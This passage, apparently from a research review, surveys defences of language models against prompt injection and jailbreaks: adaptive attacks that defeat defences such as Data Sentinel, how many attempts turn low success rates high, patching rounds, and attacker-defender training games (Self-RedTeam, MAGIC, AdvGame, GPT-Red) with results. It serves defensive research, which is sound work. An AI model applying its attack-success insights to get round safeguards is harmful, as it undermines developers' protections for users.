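Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether an input has changed the model's task. Attackers got past it in every case, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

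The defences faced different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them. It also doesn't show how many resources the attacks took, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. Their automated attacks missed some weaknesses. In a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. An adaptive test, like a fixed list, therefore gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, although the adaptive test's limit is much higher.

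Many attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes up to 500 attempts per request succeeds on more than 99% of requests. Learning from failed attempts helps further. In an experiment in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model that could revise its attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

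### Finding and repairing weaknesses

Developers can also update a defence when they discover an attack. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when this is enough. They assume that in every round of testing, each unrepaired attack has at least a probability ε of discovery, that repairs work, and that later updates preserve them. With N possible attacks, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

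$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

For 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, the developer has repaired all of them within 1,000 rounds with a probability above 95%.

Repairing all the attacks takes far fewer rounds if each repair covers a whole family. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. Repairing them one by one takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form ten families of 100 and discovering one attack is enough to repair its whole family, the average falls to about 29 rounds.

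The result changes if the attack set keeps growing, for example because the model accepts longer and longer inputs. Each attack still gets repaired eventually, but at any given time some may remain unrepaired, and an attacker needs only one. The result also relies on the strong assumption that repairs last. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

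### Training an attacker and a defender together

A developer can train a model to produce attacks, rather than collecting them, and train the defender on the results. In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then replies to it as the defender. A separate judge model scores the reply for harm and for wrong refusals, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. Including harmless requests keeps the defender from learning to refuse everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prevents this with a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless requests.

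Self-RedTeam is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium of this zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues prove that in such an equilibrium the defender replies safely to every prompt, assuming that an unsafe reply scores −1 and that refusal always scores at least 0. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could always send that prompt, and the defender's payoff would be −1. The defender could do better by always refusing, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

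Language models usually sample their replies, and in that case the argument limits only the average score on each prompt. Suppose a harmful reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and useful reply scores 1. If the attacker always sends a prompt whose best reply is a refusal, the defender refuses and gets 0. On a second prompt, the defender could reply harmfully half the time and usefully the other half, for an average of 0. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to the second prompt, so this is still a Nash equilibrium.

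*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by aiming for a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. A defender that sometimes gave a harmful reply could raise its score by refusing instead, so every reply it might give in equilibrium is safe. The attacker moves first and anticipates the reply. The equilibrium policy is the one described above, which gives the best reply to each input, so it also optimizes the worst case for the same score.

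Both theorems depend on how the defender is scored. In both methods, the defender gains or loses one amount for a harmless or harmful reply and another for deciding rightly or wrongly whether to refuse. If the two amounts are equal, a harmful answer to a request marked harmless scores 0, the same as an unnecessary refusal, so Wen and colleagues' definition would count it as safe. The theorems also do not show that training reaches the equilibrium. MAGIC alternates between training the defender against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed defender.

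### Why the attacker gets a reward of its own

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker can get the defender to produce gibberish, the defender has given neither a safe reply nor a useful one, so the attacker wins. It may then learn to cause gibberish instead of finding prompts that lead to harmful answers. Their method, AdvGame, gives the two players these goals:

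| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect it with safe, related information | Get the model to comply |
| Harmless | Help | Get the model to deflect |

Neither player gains from gibberish, so the game is not zero-sum. The attacker tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. As in Ehrenberg and colleagues' strategic training, the developer relies on an assumption about what attackers want. The assumption is reasonable for people seeking dangerous instructions, but someone who wants to disrupt a service might be satisfied with gibberish.

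Paulus and colleagues derive a unique Nash equilibrium by arguing that the defender's best policy does not depend on the attacker's. If so, the attacker's reward does not change the ideal defence and affects only which prompts the defender trains on. But their derivation lets the reply depend on the original request, which a deployed model does not see. If an attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same words, the best reply depends on how often those words come from each request. AdvGame reduces this problem by penalizing the attacker for rewrites that change a request's meaning.

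AdvGame and MAGIC use separate models for the attacker and the defender. Wen and colleagues argue that opposing goals pull shared parameters in different directions, and Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues use a single model partly because it needs less computing power.

Wallace and colleagues describe a much larger version at OpenAI. Their attacker, GPT-Red, trains against a varied group of defenders that learn at the same time, which keeps it from specializing in one model's quirks. GPT-Red is rewarded for a successful attack, and a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. A defender can resist and still fail at the task, so these rewards are not zero-sum either. GPT-Red can change one tool result or some unprivileged files and has a limited number of queries, so the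 attack set does not include everything an outsider might do. It found working attacks on all the earlier GPT-5-series models, and in scenarios from a 2025 competition it found more than human testers did. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, but Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

### What the training achieved

The table gives results, in per cent, for all three academic methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed collection of attacks, and PAIR is an automated attack that adapts to the model. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to a stronger reference model's.

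| Method | WildJailbreak success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 44.4 → 25.3 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 29.9 → 27.6 |

The scores for the untrained model differ because the papers used different judges and settings, so only changes within a row are comparable. In their own tests of Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, Wen and colleagues measured a success rate of 44.2%, and Paulus and colleagues measured 41.1%.

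Usefulness fell more on some other models. MAGIC lowered the share of preferred answers from 38.1% to 31.0% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. AdvGame left a Llama model's general knowledge almost unchanged, but the model answered only 69.9% of harmless requests worded like attacks, down from 98.8%. Models trained with Self-RedTeam stay useful largely because of extra training on ordinary instructions. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the game alone cut the share of preferred answers from 36.9% to 21.0%. The extra training raised it to 38.1%, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks also rose, from 27.2% to 37.2%.

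The evidence that the attacker needs to adapt during training is mixed. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the defender rose from 8.5% to 16.6%, with little change in usefulness. On HarmBench, the rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.1%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training against a fixed attacker instead of an adapting one lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks (12.7% against 19.8%), but the defender also answered fewer harmless requests (81.2% against 94.5%). Adaptation there mainly made the defender refuse less often.

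The trained models also remain vulnerable to attacks unlike those in training. Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame against an attacker restricted to readable text. GCG, an attack that uses unreadable text, still succeeded against AdvGame 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Its success rate against Self-RedTeam was about the same, at 23.4%. The most successful adaptive attack on MAGIC worked 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%. These were existing attacks, and a tester who designed new ones for each defence might have found higher rates.

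### Which conditions for agreement hold

As in both the worst-case and Stackelberg problems, the developer commits to a defence before the attacker chooses an input, at least until the next update. But the attack set is not fully known, and it depends on the defence. Letting a model take longer inputs or use new tools gives attackers new options, just as the defender's choice changed which attacks were possible in Goktas and Greenwald's example.

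Training also doesn't solve the optimization exactly. It replaces harm with a judge's score and stops before reaching a proven equilibrium, so the finished model may not minimize worst-case harm even over the attacks it trained on. Sampling replies at random gives little protection against an attacker who can repeat a request.

The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss for some attackers but not for others. A public model faces many types of attacker, so a cautious developer plans for every attack that any of them could use. But this worst-case planner ignores the time and money that attackers spend searching for an attack. Majumdar and Chavan model the search as a race. If the attacker finds a weakness first, it benefits until the developer repairs the weakness, but it gets nothing if the developer finds the weakness first.

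For example, suppose the attacker finds the weakness at rate a, which costs it a, and the developer finds it at rate m. The attacker wins with probability a/(a + m), gains 4 if it wins, and costs the developer 10. Its expected payoff is

$$\frac{4a}{a+m}-a,$$

so its best effort is 2√m − m if m is below 4, and zero otherwise. The developer starts at m = 1 and can buy each further unit for 1. Without further spending, the attacker chooses a = 1, wins half the time and costs the developer 5 on average. By spending 3 to reach m = 4, the developer deters the attack completely.

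A worst-case planner would not spend the 3, because an attacker with unlimited effort almost always wins the race whatever the value of m, leaving an expected loss close to 10. The Stackelberg planner saves 2 if its estimate of the attacker's costs is right. But if automated tools cut the attacker's cost per unit of search to a quarter, the attacker would win half the time even at m = 4. The developer would then lose 8, including the 3 it spent, compared with 7.5 if it had spent nothing.
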